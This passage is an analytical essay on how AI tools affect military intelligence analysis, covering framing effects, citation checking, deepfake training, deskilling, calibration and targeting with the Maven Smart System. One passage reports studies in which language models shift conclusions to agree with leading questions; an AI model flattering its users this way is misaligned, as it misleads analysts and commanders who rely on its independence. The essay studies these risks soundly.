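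The experiment was also limited to one event and to text. It tested deepCOM's functions together, so nobody knows which of them helped. The participants were students, and working analysts might gain more or less. One of the four authors, Sascha Krstanovic, works for Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, although the paper declares no commercial conflict of interest. The tool dates from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may be better at recognising when the reports contain no answer. A unit could check this by asking its own system a few questions that its reports don't answer.

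### How a tool frames the problem

The researchers in Munich wrote the questions themselves, but an analyst at work often has to decide what to ask, and may turn to a language model for help with that too. Debora Pfaff of the US National Intelligence University argued in *Studies in Intelligence* in June 2026 that this makes generative AI different from earlier tools. Better sensors and faster computers gave analysts more material, but people still formed the hypotheses and argued over them. A language model can propose hypotheses, summarise the evidence and draft the narrative, so it affects how analysts frame a problem before they weigh the answers. It can affect the framing again at each later step, because the analyst keeps consulting it.

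Pfaff draws on Edwin Hutchins's theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking takes place across people, their tools and their surroundings as well as inside individual heads. On this view, changing an analyst's tools can change the assessment even if the analyst is as able and careful as before. Pfaff expects that analysts may drift towards mainstream interpretations, and that junior analysts may have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach them to judge evidence. Under time pressure, analysts may also accept an AI draft uncritically, becoming arbiters of the machine's reasoning instead of doing their own.

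The essay is an argument and includes no experiment. It cites language models' own answers about whether they can reason, which are poor evidence of what they can do. But its claim about framing doesn't depend on those answers, and researchers have measured some of what the claim predicts.

In one such study, researchers scored intelligence reports written by Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot against ODNI's tradecraft standards and compared them with human analysts' work. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models did best on clear argument, relevance and the analysis of alternatives. They were weak at describing the quality of sources, expressing uncertainty and separating facts from assumptions and judgments. Such a draft would read well but give the reader little help in checking it. The high marks for alternatives count somewhat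 against Pfaff's argument, since a model that lists several explanations could also widen an analyst's view.

An analyst's wording can also influence the model. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading language models on artificial data with a known right answer. The models most likely to reach the right conclusion after a neutral question were often also the most likely to change it when the wording was leading. A unit that buys the model with the highest test scores may therefore get one that agrees too readily with its analysts. If the brigade's analyst asks for "signs that the battalion is preparing to cross", the model may be more likely to conclude that it is.

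Ellison (2026) argues in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* that people examine an output less carefully when it matches what they expected. If the software also repeats the analyst's expectation, the analyst could take the repetition for confirmation, something like the "scenario fulfillment" aboard the Vincennes. Nobody seems to have tested this combination on intelligence analysts. An analyst can partly guard against it by asking separately for evidence of a crossing and evidence of an exercise, then comparing the answers.

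### When analysts reach the same conclusion

Commanders usually give more weight to a conclusion that two analysts have reached separately. Suppose an analyst predicts a crossing in 80 per cent of cases when one is coming and 20 per cent when none is. One such prediction multiplies the odds by four, which raises the brigade's initial estimate of a crossing from 20 per cent to 50. A second, independent prediction multiplies the odds by four again and raises the estimate to 80 per cent. But if both analysts took the prediction from the same AI summary, the estimate should stay at 50 per cent. This is circular reporting again, though it can happen without either analyst repeating what the other wrote.

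There is some evidence that language models narrow the range of ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five datasets and found that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 resembled one another significantly more than people's ideas did, though the difference ranged from small to very large. The paper covered tasks such as thinking of new uses for an object, and the models are now old. It also compared models working alone with people working without them, whereas an analyst can reject or add to what a model proposes.

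*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that submissions people finished with AI became more alike in syntax but did not narrow comparably in meaning. If the same were true of intelligence reports, they would read more alike but still differ in their assessments of the adversary.

Similar wording could still do some harm. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Washington Technology (*The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, 2026) that such wording removes signals about who wrote a text, which help a reader evaluate it. Dehghani also thinks that the models' orderly, step-by-step style may discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches they sometimes need to spot a rare exception. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement of intelligence work.

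In intelligence analysis, errors matter more than style. Earlier research reviewed in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that organisations using the same model can make the same mistakes in the same cases. Pfaff therefore recommends using several models alongside human judgment. A second model would help less if it were trained on much of the same text as the first, or if both were given the same incomplete set of reports. An analyst who has not seen either model's answer is a better source of independent confirmation.

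### Whether people open the sources

DeepCOM gave references with its answers, and an analyst who opened them could have caught both wrong answers to the trick questions. Studies of civilians suggest that many people don't check references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. On every system, the students moved the cursor over fewer than a quarter of the references and opened fewer still. ChatGPT's references received the most attention, with students hovering over about 22 per cent and opening about 12 per cent. Most satisfaction ratings were still above four out of five. The study was very small, and a wrong answer about autumn leaves would have mattered little to the students.

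Citations can also increase trust among people who never open them. Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because they found the citations irrelevant, or because doubtful readers were more likely to check.

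Professionals sometimes fail to check sources too. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 researchers admitted citing papers that an AI had suggested without reading them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. A display that makes checking easier may not be enough to change this. *PaperTrail* (2026) broke AI answers into separate claims and showed 26 researchers which ones the sources supported. The researchers trusted the answers less than with an ordinary display but kept relying on them.

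Intelligence analysts have stronger reasons than other users to check an AI tool's references, because their standards require them to describe their sources and a mistake can lead to deaths. No one has yet measured whether they check more often. An agency could do so fairly cheaply by logging which references its analysts open before they submit a report.

### Telling real images from generated ones

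The source behind a reference may itself be false. After a small earthquake in England in December 2025, an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge appeared online. The operator stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested whether a short lesson helps analysts recognise such pictures.

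In 2024, 32 intelligence analysts employed by the US government each judged 40 images as real or AI-generated, took a 30-minute lesson, and judged 40 more. An expert showed them typical faults in generated images, such as impossible hands, waxy skin, garbled lettering and inconsistent shadows. The lesson also included seven real photographs with flaws such as compression marks, to teach the analysts that an oddity doesn't prove an image is fake. One group judged the two sets of 40 images in one order, and the other group judged them in the opposite order.

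Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 72 per cent by 9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). They attribute the improvement to real images, on which they report a gain of 14.2 points. The 4-point gain they estimate for generated images was not statistically significant. The group averages implied by their published regression give a different result.

| Images | Set | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
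|---|---|---|---|
| All | A | 72% | 78% |
| All | B | 68% | 73% |
| Real | A | 67% | 71% |
| Real | B | 61% | 63% |
| AI-generated | A | 78% | 87% |
| AI-generated | B | 77% | 84% |

Accuracy rose from 72 to 73 per cent in the group that started with Set A, and from 68 to 78 per cent in the group that started with Set B. The published 9 points is the difference between those two changes. But both groups took the lesson, so that difference shows only that Set A was easier than Set B. The effect of the lesson is the average of the changes, about 5.5 points. By the same method, accuracy rose by about 8 points on generated images and 3 on real ones, so most of the improvement came from spotting fakes.

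The lesson seems to have worked, though less well than reported. The researchers also calculated how well analysts could tell the two kinds of image apart, averaged over both orders, and found a significant improvement. But the test came straight after the lesson, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. Image generators have also improved since 2024 and may no longer produce the faults the expert pointed out.

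Even after the lesson, the analysts mistook about a third of the real photographs for fakes. Half of the test images were generated, and people who expect fewer fakes would probably reject fewer real photographs. But an analyst who made this mistake nearly as often with photographs of the depot, and discarded every suspicious one, would lose a lot of good evidence. It would be safer to keep a suspicious photograph, note the doubt, and look for another source.

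### Loss of skill

*The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also in *Studies in Intelligence*, warned that AI could become a crutch and leave analysts less able to think for themselves. Experiments have since found short-term effects of this kind in other kinds of work.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant that had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

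That comparison was unfair to the AI group. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could reach three by copying the assistant's answers. The second trial selected people by a test taken beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77. This gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not. A third trial tested reading comprehension, which is closer to an analyst's work, and also found that the AI group performed worse once the AI was gone.

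In the second trial, people who mainly asked the assistant for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems by themselves, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. The groups had done similarly well beforehand, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so differences in motivation could explain part of the gap. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also found, in a logic-puzzle experiment, that people who asked for help did worse after the help ended. Both studies suggest that an analyst who uses AI to find a report and then reads it will keep more skill than one who asks only for the conclusion.

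A 15-minute session can't show whether a professional with 20 years' experience loses skill. The best-known field evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. After hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent before. Just Security, an online national security forum, has cited this research in a warning about critical thinking among security staff. But as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out, the study followed only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Other measures, such as the number of growths found per examination, did not fall significantly.

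Those doctors had learned their trade before the AI arrived. Pfaff's concern is that junior analysts might never acquire the skill, which a study that follows experienced people can't detect. An intelligence school could test for this by giving half of each intake AI tools from the start and the other half only after a year, then having both groups assess a set of contradictory reports without AI.

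## Building real-world interpretation into the system

An analyst can read every source behind an output and still misread the output. In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander wants to know where an armoured battalion has its headquarters. A program that combines maps, satellite pictures and reports labels a building in a nearby town "military site, 80 per cent". That could mean that the army built the building, that soldiers are there today, or that the headquarters is inside. Only the last meaning would answer the commander's question.

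The program has identified a building as a barracks, based on a 2016 survey, an allied unit's report with the same description, and yesterday's satellite picture, which shows six lorries in the yard. All three sources are genuine, but the army left in 2019 and the building is now a clinic. To catch the error, the analyst has to know how old the survey is, that the allied unit copied it, and that clinics receive lorries too.

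An interpretation requirement specifies what a system must record or show so that a person can judge what an output means in the actual situation. Engineers can build the requirement into the software, and testers can check whether the software meets it.

### From a need to a test

The requirement "The analyst should understand the age of the evidence" is too vague to build. A usable version would be "For every building it flags, the system shows the date someone last observed how people were using that building." The brigade can then test the software by loading 100 records with known dates, and reject it if it shows more than one wrong date.

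Rules for analysts already describe many of these needs. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for AI that lets staff follow the US standards for analysis and for sourcing, the latter found in ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. The pangearesearch newsletter *Show Your Work* explains that analysts must cite a source whenever a judgment, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level depends on it, even if they don't quote it.

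The table turns eight such needs into requirements for the program that flagged the clinic.

| Stage | Requirement | Mechanism | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Date and origin of every source | Each record keeps its observation date, its collector and every processing step | Load the 2016 survey today and see which date appears |
| Data | Expiry of old data | Each kind of information has a date by which someone must recheck it | Set the system's clock forward five years |
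| Model | Contrary evidence and other explanations | A separate search looks for signs that the building is something else | Plant a web page with a clinic's opening hours |
| Model | The option to answer "not enough evidence" | The system withholds a label if the evidence falls below a set minimum | Remove the sources that hold the answer and ask again |
| Display | Links to the original | Each claim opens the exact passage or picture | Open 100 links and count how many support the claim |
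| Display | Likelihood separate from analytic confidence | The screen has two fields, each with its own reasons | Delete half the sources and see whether confidence falls |
| Report | Labels on what the machine wrote | A tag travels with the text and data | Copy a paragraph into another report and look for the tag |
| Report | Logs for later review | The system saves the sources, model version and threshold behind each output | Ask an outsider to reconstruct the flag a month later |

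### Where the data came from and when they expire

If the software dates each entry by when it was last processed, a 2016 survey processed today will look new. The system therefore has to preserve the date of observation through every later step.

Buildings change use, so survey entries become less reliable as they age. Suppose that 5 per cent of the region's military buildings pass into civilian hands each year. After *t* years, the share of the survey's entries that are still correct is 0.95 to the power of *t*, or about 60 per cent after ten years. If the commander wants each entry to have at least an 80 per cent chance of being correct, someone has to recheck it after about four years. Sightings of lorries in a yard have to be rechecked much sooner. If one in ten lorries leaves every hour, the chance that a given lorry is still there falls below 80 per cent soon after two hours.

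The system should keep expired records, because armies sometimes return to old barracks, but it should stop treating them as proof of who is there now. Outdated information of this kind is also at issue in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

An allied report that copies a survey adds no new evidence. A system that records where its information came from can trace both documents to the same observation and count it once. Testers can check this by entering the same record through three different units and confirming that the program's score doesn't rise.

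Why someone collected the data also matters. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the UK defence ministry's science laboratory, uses crime figures as an example. A police officer who settles a matter with a verbal warning may produce no data, so the figures are a poor measure of prevented crime. The guide also warns that people who "clean" data without knowing its history can remove its meaning. Perhaps the 2016 surveyors were listing army property, whether or not soldiers lived there. Someone who later kept only the names and coordinates would have deleted the column that recorded this.

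*Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines how the US Air Force combines several kinds of intelligence to find and track targets. It recommends building datasets carefully and attaching the right metadata, such as dates and origins. This supports "object-based production", in which a system gathers everything known about one person, place or thing into a single record. For the brigade, that would put the barracks survey and the clinic's website side by side, provided both entries identify the same building.

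### What the model's label means

A program learns what "military site" means from examples that people have labelled. Dstl's guide traces the categories in ImageNet, a large collection of pictures used to train image-recognition programs, to a word database begun in 1985. That database was based on a collection of texts mostly published around 1961. A military detector's categories may have a similarly odd history. If its trainers labelled any walled compound with lorries as a military site, the program applied their definition correctly when it labelled the clinic as one. The analyst should be able to open that definition from the label.

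Warren and colleagues argue that analysts can anticipate a system's errors if they understand the limits of its training data. An analyst who knew that the training pictures included few clinics would have reason to doubt this flag before looking at any other source.

At the model stage, the software should also run a second search for what else the building might be. A program that looks only for signs of a military site is unlikely to retrieve a clinic's opening hours, and ODNI's analytic standards require reports to acknowledge significant information both for and against a judgment.

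Good scores on reading tests don't show that a language model will notice the conflict between the survey and the website. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri et al., 2026) suggests extending its benchmark to claims that span several documents, which would help identify where sources agree and conflict. The brigade needs that skill because each source is clear when read alone, and the conflict appears only when the two are compared.

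### Answering "not enough evidence"

Sometimes a system should give no label. The AI search in the Munich experiment failed two trick questions because it always found a passage that looked like an answer. Developers have begun to test whether models decline to answer when evidence is missing. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) includes this skill, called abstention, among the five it tests in models that answer from retrieved documents.

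Abstention makes a system's remaining answers more accurate but leaves more work for analysts. Suppose a system answers 200 questions about buildings and gets 160 right, or 80 per cent. Engineers then make it abstain on the 50 questions with the weakest evidence, 25 of which it had answered correctly. It now gets 135 of 150 right, or 90 per cent, but analysts have to answer the other 50 themselves. A test must therefore include both questions with answers in the sources and questions without them, because a useless program that always abstained would get every question of the second kind right.

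The system should also give its reason for abstaining, so that people know what to do next. If no source covers a building after 2016, the brigade can send a drone, and if two recent sources disagree, the analyst can read both.

### Checking what 80 per cent means

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. If the brigade establishes the actual use of 300 buildings that the system marked as 80 per cent likely to be military, about 240 should prove to be military. If only 180 do, the system is overconfident, and the staff should read its "80 per cent" as 60 per cent until engineers correct it.

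Small samples can mislead. If the brigade checked only 50 buildings, a perfectly calibrated program would usually get between 35 and 45 right, or 70 to 90 per cent. The staff should also choose the buildings at random, because checking only those that another source has already linked to the army will make the program look better than it is.

An average can also hide a local problem, as in these invented results.

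| Location | Buildings marked 80% | Actually military | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Town | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Total | 300 | 240 | 80% |

The program is perfectly calibrated overall, but the building in question is in the town, where scores of "80 per cent" have been right half the time. It would help to require the display to show how often this score has been right in similar places, and how many cases that figure is based on.

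To be useful, a system has to be calibrated and also give military buildings higher scores than other buildings. If a fifth of the buildings in an area are military, a system that gave every building a 20 per cent chance of being military would be calibrated, but it couldn't help anyone choose where to look.

Software that converts these scores into words also has to use its readers' scale, because 80 per cent is at the top of "likely" on the ODNI scale but well within "likely" on the NATO scale.

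### Why this fails for enemy plans

Somebody can eventually enter the building and look, but nobody can inspect an enemy's intentions in the same way. C. Anthony Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, argues that checks of reliability work for programs that classify objects but help least with predictions and assessments of intent. Their truth is unknown in advance, and people may still dispute it afterwards. (Pfaff directs research at the US Army War College and is a different author from Debora Pfaff, who wrote about how language models frame problems.)

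*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) uses John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle has a right answer, which more data can often help find. A mystery has no answer that anyone can confirm. Who uses the building is a puzzle, but what the enemy commander will do if the brigade reinforces the river is closer to a mystery.

The outcome alone can't show whether the program's assessment of intent was sound. Suppose the program marks "the battalion intends to cross" as 80 per cent likely and no crossing follows. The program may have been wrong, or the enemy commander may have planned to cross but cancelled after seeing the brigade prepare in response to the warning. Even if the battalion does cross, the program might have relied on a pattern that had nothing to do with the commander's decision.

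Analysts can turn part of a mystery into a puzzle, so the distinction is not absolute. Whether a force "intends to cross" may have no clear answer, but analysts can check the forecast that "at least one company will cross by Friday". ODNI asks analysts to state the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, partly so that others can assess accuracy later.

But a brigade would collect such answers slowly. By the usual statistical formula, it would need about 36 forecasts with known outcomes to reliably tell whether events the program rates 80 per cent likely happen 80 per cent of the time or only 60 per cent. At five forecasts a year, that would take about seven years, and both the enemy and the software would have changed by then. Pooling forecasts from many units would help only if they faced similar opponents.

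For judgments of intent, a system's designers should therefore put more effort into showing the assumptions, the rival explanations and the observations that would change the conclusion. Military exercises can partly test these judgments, because the umpires know what the opposing team planned. But an opposing team from one's own army may think more like the system's designers than a real enemy would.

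### What reaches the commander

Based on the calibration record, the building has an even chance of being military, and the clinic's website lowers that chance. The brigade's report might therefore read: "The building was a barracks in 2016. It is unlikely that soldiers use it now, because a clinic gives the same address. Our confidence is low, because nobody has observed who enters the building." From this report, unlike one that read "Military site, 80 per cent", the commander learns what the analysts think, why they think so, and that a drone could settle the question.

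*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) recommends presenting technical detail in layers. The assessment itself should make sense to non-technical readers, while details of the system's performance and limits should be available on request. The paper also proposes short expert briefings before important decisions that depend heavily on AI. The research was done for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government.

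Readers also need to know what the machine contributed. ODNI's AI directive requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies may omit the notice for operational or security reasons. The directive also largely exempts free public AI tools that staff use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. NGA uses the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). NGA's director suggested in 2025 that it was the first of the 18 US intelligence agencies to use such a label routinely, according to Breaking Defense.

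A general label for AI use will become less informative as more reports carry it. A more specific label, such as "A program found the building and an analyst wrote the assessment", would help readers see where to look for each kind of mistake. If a program had also drafted the assessment, readers would have more reason to check which explanations it left out.

Under the same directive, agencies must be able to audit their AI, keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable, and list their models in a central registry. Staff must be able to challenge a machine's findings and reject or replace them. For these checks to work after the event, the log has to preserve the sources as they stood at the time of the original query. An investigator who repeats the query a month later might get a different answer if someone has since added the clinic to the database.

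### Linking accuracy to usefulness

Accuracy can be a poor guide for a unit choosing which of two programs will help its analysts more. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021) describes a method developed at RAND for assessing this. The method starts with what the next person in the intelligence process does with an output, then works back from the consequences of an error to the system's error rates.

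Their method sorts systems by whether they evaluate finished reports, process data without supervision (by translating intercepts, for example), direct collection, or prioritise information for analysts. The last group is the easiest to model. A unit can count the time an analyst loses to a false alert, but it can't easily measure the harm from a missed item, because nobody knows how one unseen report would have changed a decision. The researchers therefore calculate how many useful items an analyst will find in the time available.

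In RAND's invented example, an analyst receives 10,000 images a day but can review only 100. Ten of the 10,000 are useful, so an analyst choosing at random would find one useful image every ten days on average. The table compares two systems that could help.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful images flagged | 62% | 10% |
| Other images wrongly flagged | 2% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 98% | 99% |
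| Total flagged per day | about 206 | about 101 |
| Useful images found in 100 reviews | 3 | 1 |

The less accurate system finds three times as many useful images. Accuracy counts every correctly ignored image as a success, and almost none of the images are useful, so a program that flagged nothing would be 99.9 per cent accurate.

Under fairly mild assumptions, the best threshold flags exactly as many items as the analysts can review. The brigade's two thresholds from earlier illustrate this. If the analysts have time for 174 reviews, they see 75 real vehicles with the stricter threshold and only about 27 with the original. If they have time for 585, they see all 90 real vehicles that the original flags, but only about 76 with the stricter one, even if they spend the spare time on random unflagged objects.

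This rule takes the number of analysts as given, so a commander can't use it to decide whether to assign more. For that decision, RAND's method plots the number of useful items found against the number reviewed. On one curve, analysts who review 20 per cent of the items find about 90 per cent of the useful ones, but they have to do twice the work to find nearly all of them. The commander still has to decide whether the additional items are worth the extra work.

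The model is deliberately simple. It treats every item as either useful or useless, gives each the same review time and assumes that analysts can't guess which flagged items are promising. Ish and colleagues also found obstacles to a similarly detailed analysis of systems that process data without supervision. These include systems that translate and summarise, so the method is weakest for some of the work that language models now do.

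If a targeting cell will be the next to use the system's flag on a building, the system's accuracy across all the region's buildings is nearly irrelevant. The brigade should ask what share of the town buildings marked "military site" are actually used by soldiers today.

### Pfaff's data layers and measures of fit

C. Anthony Pfaff wants to evaluate how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits the situation in which it operates. Pfaff credits the division of the data into three layers to an unpublished 2024 monograph by Joseph O'Callaghan. Foundational data, such as maps, strategic intelligence and policy, change slowly. Contextual data help commanders understand an operation, for instance by showing how a battalion usually supplies its headquarters. Situational data, such as a picture of six lorries taken yesterday, come from sensors and units in the field.

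A system that connects the layers can reveal contradictions between them. The lorries are consistent with a headquarters, but a supply pattern might show that the battalion's fuel goes to a different part of town. But because everyone uses the foundational layer as a reference, an old survey in it can influence every later judgment. When a new report of a clinic conflicts with the foundational record, the system should show both rather than automatically favour the record.

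Pfaff then proposes three measures of fit.

| Measure | What it assesses | Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational fit | Whether the system presents relevant facts accurately and clearly | Missed and false anomalies; how often inputs differ from the training data | Whether the display improves understanding |
| Inferential fit | Whether people and software together form plausible, coherent explanations | Contradictions between data layers | How plausible an explanation is, and whether it justifies action |
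| Output and adaptive fit | Whether decisions are sound and improve with feedback | Time taken to revise an assessment after new information | Whether another action would have worked better |

Even the measurable parts need careful interpretation. For anomaly detection, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate into one number between 0 and 1. The brigade's figures give an F1 score of 0.26 for the original threshold and 0.55 for the stricter one. The stricter threshold scores higher, but a commander looking for a single missile launcher might reasonably choose the original. RAND had already warned in 2021 that nobody can say how much a higher F1 score improves a system's effectiveness without connecting it to actual consequences.

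The harder parts depend on scores that people assign. Pfaff proposes that staff rate how well each explanation accounts for the evidence, and acknowledges that a commander's threshold for action may make some results subjective. The shorter essay recommends scoring fit in every decision cycle and tracking the trend. Falling scores could show that the system no longer suits the situation, but rising scores might only mean that the staff had grown used to it, especially if they also did the scoring.

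To test the scores, a unit could have two teams rate the same explanations separately. If the teams often disagreed, the ratings would reflect the teams more than the system. The unit could also secretly replace current data with old data in an exercise and see whether the fit scores fell. Until someone runs such trials, the measures are better used as questions for a staff discussion than as a pass mark for buying software.

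### Which display features improve judgment

People often want features that raise their trust in a system, but more trust doesn't always produce better judgment. Hughes and colleagues ran a simulated election-security crisis with 16 senior British officials, using made-up outputs from a classification program. They also consulted 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. Decision-makers were more willing to trust AI findings that matched non-AI sources they could interpret. They were also more confident in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to explain their causes.

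Both preferences seem sensible, but the study did not measure whether they led to better decisions, and the officials knew researchers were watching. The allied report about the barracks would have reassured them too, although it only repeated the survey.

Explanations have a mixed record. Hughes and colleagues describe techniques such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a result. In the case of the clinic, such a technique might highlight the lorries. That would correctly show why the program flagged the building, but it could also make the wrong label look more reasonable. The review by Romeo and Conti found that some explanations increase misplaced trust, and the Israeli experiments did not settle whether explanations improved decisions.

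The experiments with random citations showed that links to sources also raise trust among people who never open them. The most promising evidence is for displays that give the reader something specific to verify. In the small study of a web-browsing agent, people caught more wrong answers with a list of requirements and assumptions than with a flowchart of the agent's steps. However, a more polished list made them more confident in the wrong answers they missed.

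For the flagged building, this evidence favours a plain line such as "Last observed use: barracks, 2016" over a coloured map of what influenced the score. Because people open few links, the first screen should include the date of the last observation and the strongest contrary evidence. Model details can go behind a link. If all eight requirements were on the first screen, analysts would probably read none of them properly. Warren and colleagues already advise the Air Force to take complaints of "tool fatigue" seriously and choose tools that fit existing ways of working.

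### Testing with analysts

Engineers can confirm that a date appears on the screen, but only a test with analysts can show whether analysts notice it. In a randomised trial, some analysts would see the date displayed prominently and others would have to open a menu to find it. Both groups would judge the same mixture of right and wrong flags, so the brigade could tell whether the prominent date helped analysts distinguish right flags from wrong ones or just made them more suspicious of all flags.

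Such a trial can be fairly small. If the new display cut the share of wrong flags that analysts accept from 30 to 15 per cent, about 120 judgments of wrong flags per display would usually be enough to detect the difference. Ten analysts per group could each judge 12 wrong flags, but repeated judgments by one person carry less information than judgments by different people, so the brigade should plan for more.

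Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, which documents emerging solutions to the particular difficulties of trials of people working with AI. These include shared libraries of standard tasks and evaluation tools that track versions. Version tracking matters because a supplier could update the model halfway through the brigade's trial, and the results from the two halves would then be for different systems.

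Dstl's researchers found experiments less helpful than they had hoped. Armed forces have few analysts to spare, and people rarely learn what would have happened if they had decided differently. Dstl recommends trying tools in realistic conditions, letting users help define success, and asking them about their workload before and after they start using a tool. Some analysts told the researchers that working with AI felt like "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius", a problem that accuracy scores don't measure.

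Controlled trials and field observation suit different questions. Testers can settle whether a date should appear on the first screen with a controlled trial, because they know which flags are wrong. It is harder to tell whether the whole system helps a brigade understand its enemy, and field observation may be the best evidence available for that.

### Monitoring after deployment

Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models* reports that NGA has launched a pilot scheme to accredit AI models by evaluating how developers built and tested them. This is useful, but it can't establish how a model will perform at a particular place and time. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest that each organisation check a system for its own specific problem, using an accredited process. They also cite research in which machine-learning models degraded over time in 91 per cent of cases,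 as new data drifted away from the training data.

ODNI's directive calls for continuing or periodic tests to detect unexpected changes in performance. An agency must also give at least 30 days' notice of an expected change that could seriously affect another agency's work. A brigade that receives flags from a national agency would want similar notice, because a new model could immediately invalidate the brigade's calibration record.

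Repeated testing produces false alarms. RAND gives the example of a program that recognises ten types of tank. If its accuracy on each type has a 95 per cent chance of lying within the stated margin of error, there is up to a 40 per cent chance that its accuracy on at least one type lies outside that margin. One bad result among many is therefore a reason to test that type again before switching the program off.

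The brigade can also monitor directly whether the program meets the interpretation requirements, for example by tracking the age of the newest source behind each flag, the share of links that still open, and how often the program abstains. If abstentions fell from 20 to 5 per cent after an update, with no new sources to explain the drop, the program might have started guessing.

RAND also advises checking whether people still use the system as its buyers intended. If a targeting cell started choosing target buildings from a map made to help convoys avoid checkpoints, the old error rate would no longer be acceptable, even if the program worked as before.

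## Review at scale: Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran used AI-supported intelligence to help choose thousands of targets within weeks. A brigade with a few days to spare can date its sources, log its decisions and test its own analysts, but outsiders can reconstruct only part of what the reviewers did in these two campaigns. Some of the evidence is official, and much of the rest comes from journalists' unnamed sources or is inferred from satellite images and simple arithmetic.

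### What the Maven Smart System does

*Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), which the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer gave to a House subcommittee in May, presents the official history of Project Maven. The project began in 2017, when US intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat. Its engineers built models to alert an analyst as soon as an object of interest appeared.

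Palantir's Maven Smart System now takes in much more than video, including signals intelligence and commercial data. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, describes it as combining intelligence from many sources to identify and prioritise targets. Its users therefore see detected objects and ranked recommendations together on a shared display. Stanley puts the number of users at more than 50,000, from operators in the field to the president.

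US officials say that people make the decision to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal decisions, KTVZ reported. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and led the Iran campaign, has also said that humans make the final decision, according to the moderator of a Council on Foreign Relations event.

These statements concern the last step, approving a strike. People or software must first turn a detection into a target record, check the sources behind the record, and rank the target against others. An officer can approve a strike even if nobody has checked the record for years. Congress may not know whether a person is always involved in even the last step. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*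 that he lacked that level of detail and was "not looking for detail like that".

### Twenty people doing the work of 2,000

Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Probasco, report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell with 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 support staff for the earlier cell. They also write that the time needed to target accurately fell by a factor of 100. That figure may actually be the staffing ratio, since 2,000 divided by 20 is also 100.

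Kahn and colleagues present the comparison without an error rate for either group. Twenty people could produce as many targets as 2,000 and still make more mistakes, especially if some of the 2,000 were checking other people's work. The result shows that software can replace a great deal of labour, but it is unclear whether the software also replaced the checking.

In older Pentagon data, Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects and human analysts 84 per cent, according to figures that Bloomberg first published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models have probably improved on this. In *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026), Paul Damchik, a senior adviser on Army intelligence, says automated target recognition has "earned its place". But he also said in November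 that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today", although AI helps with research and searches.

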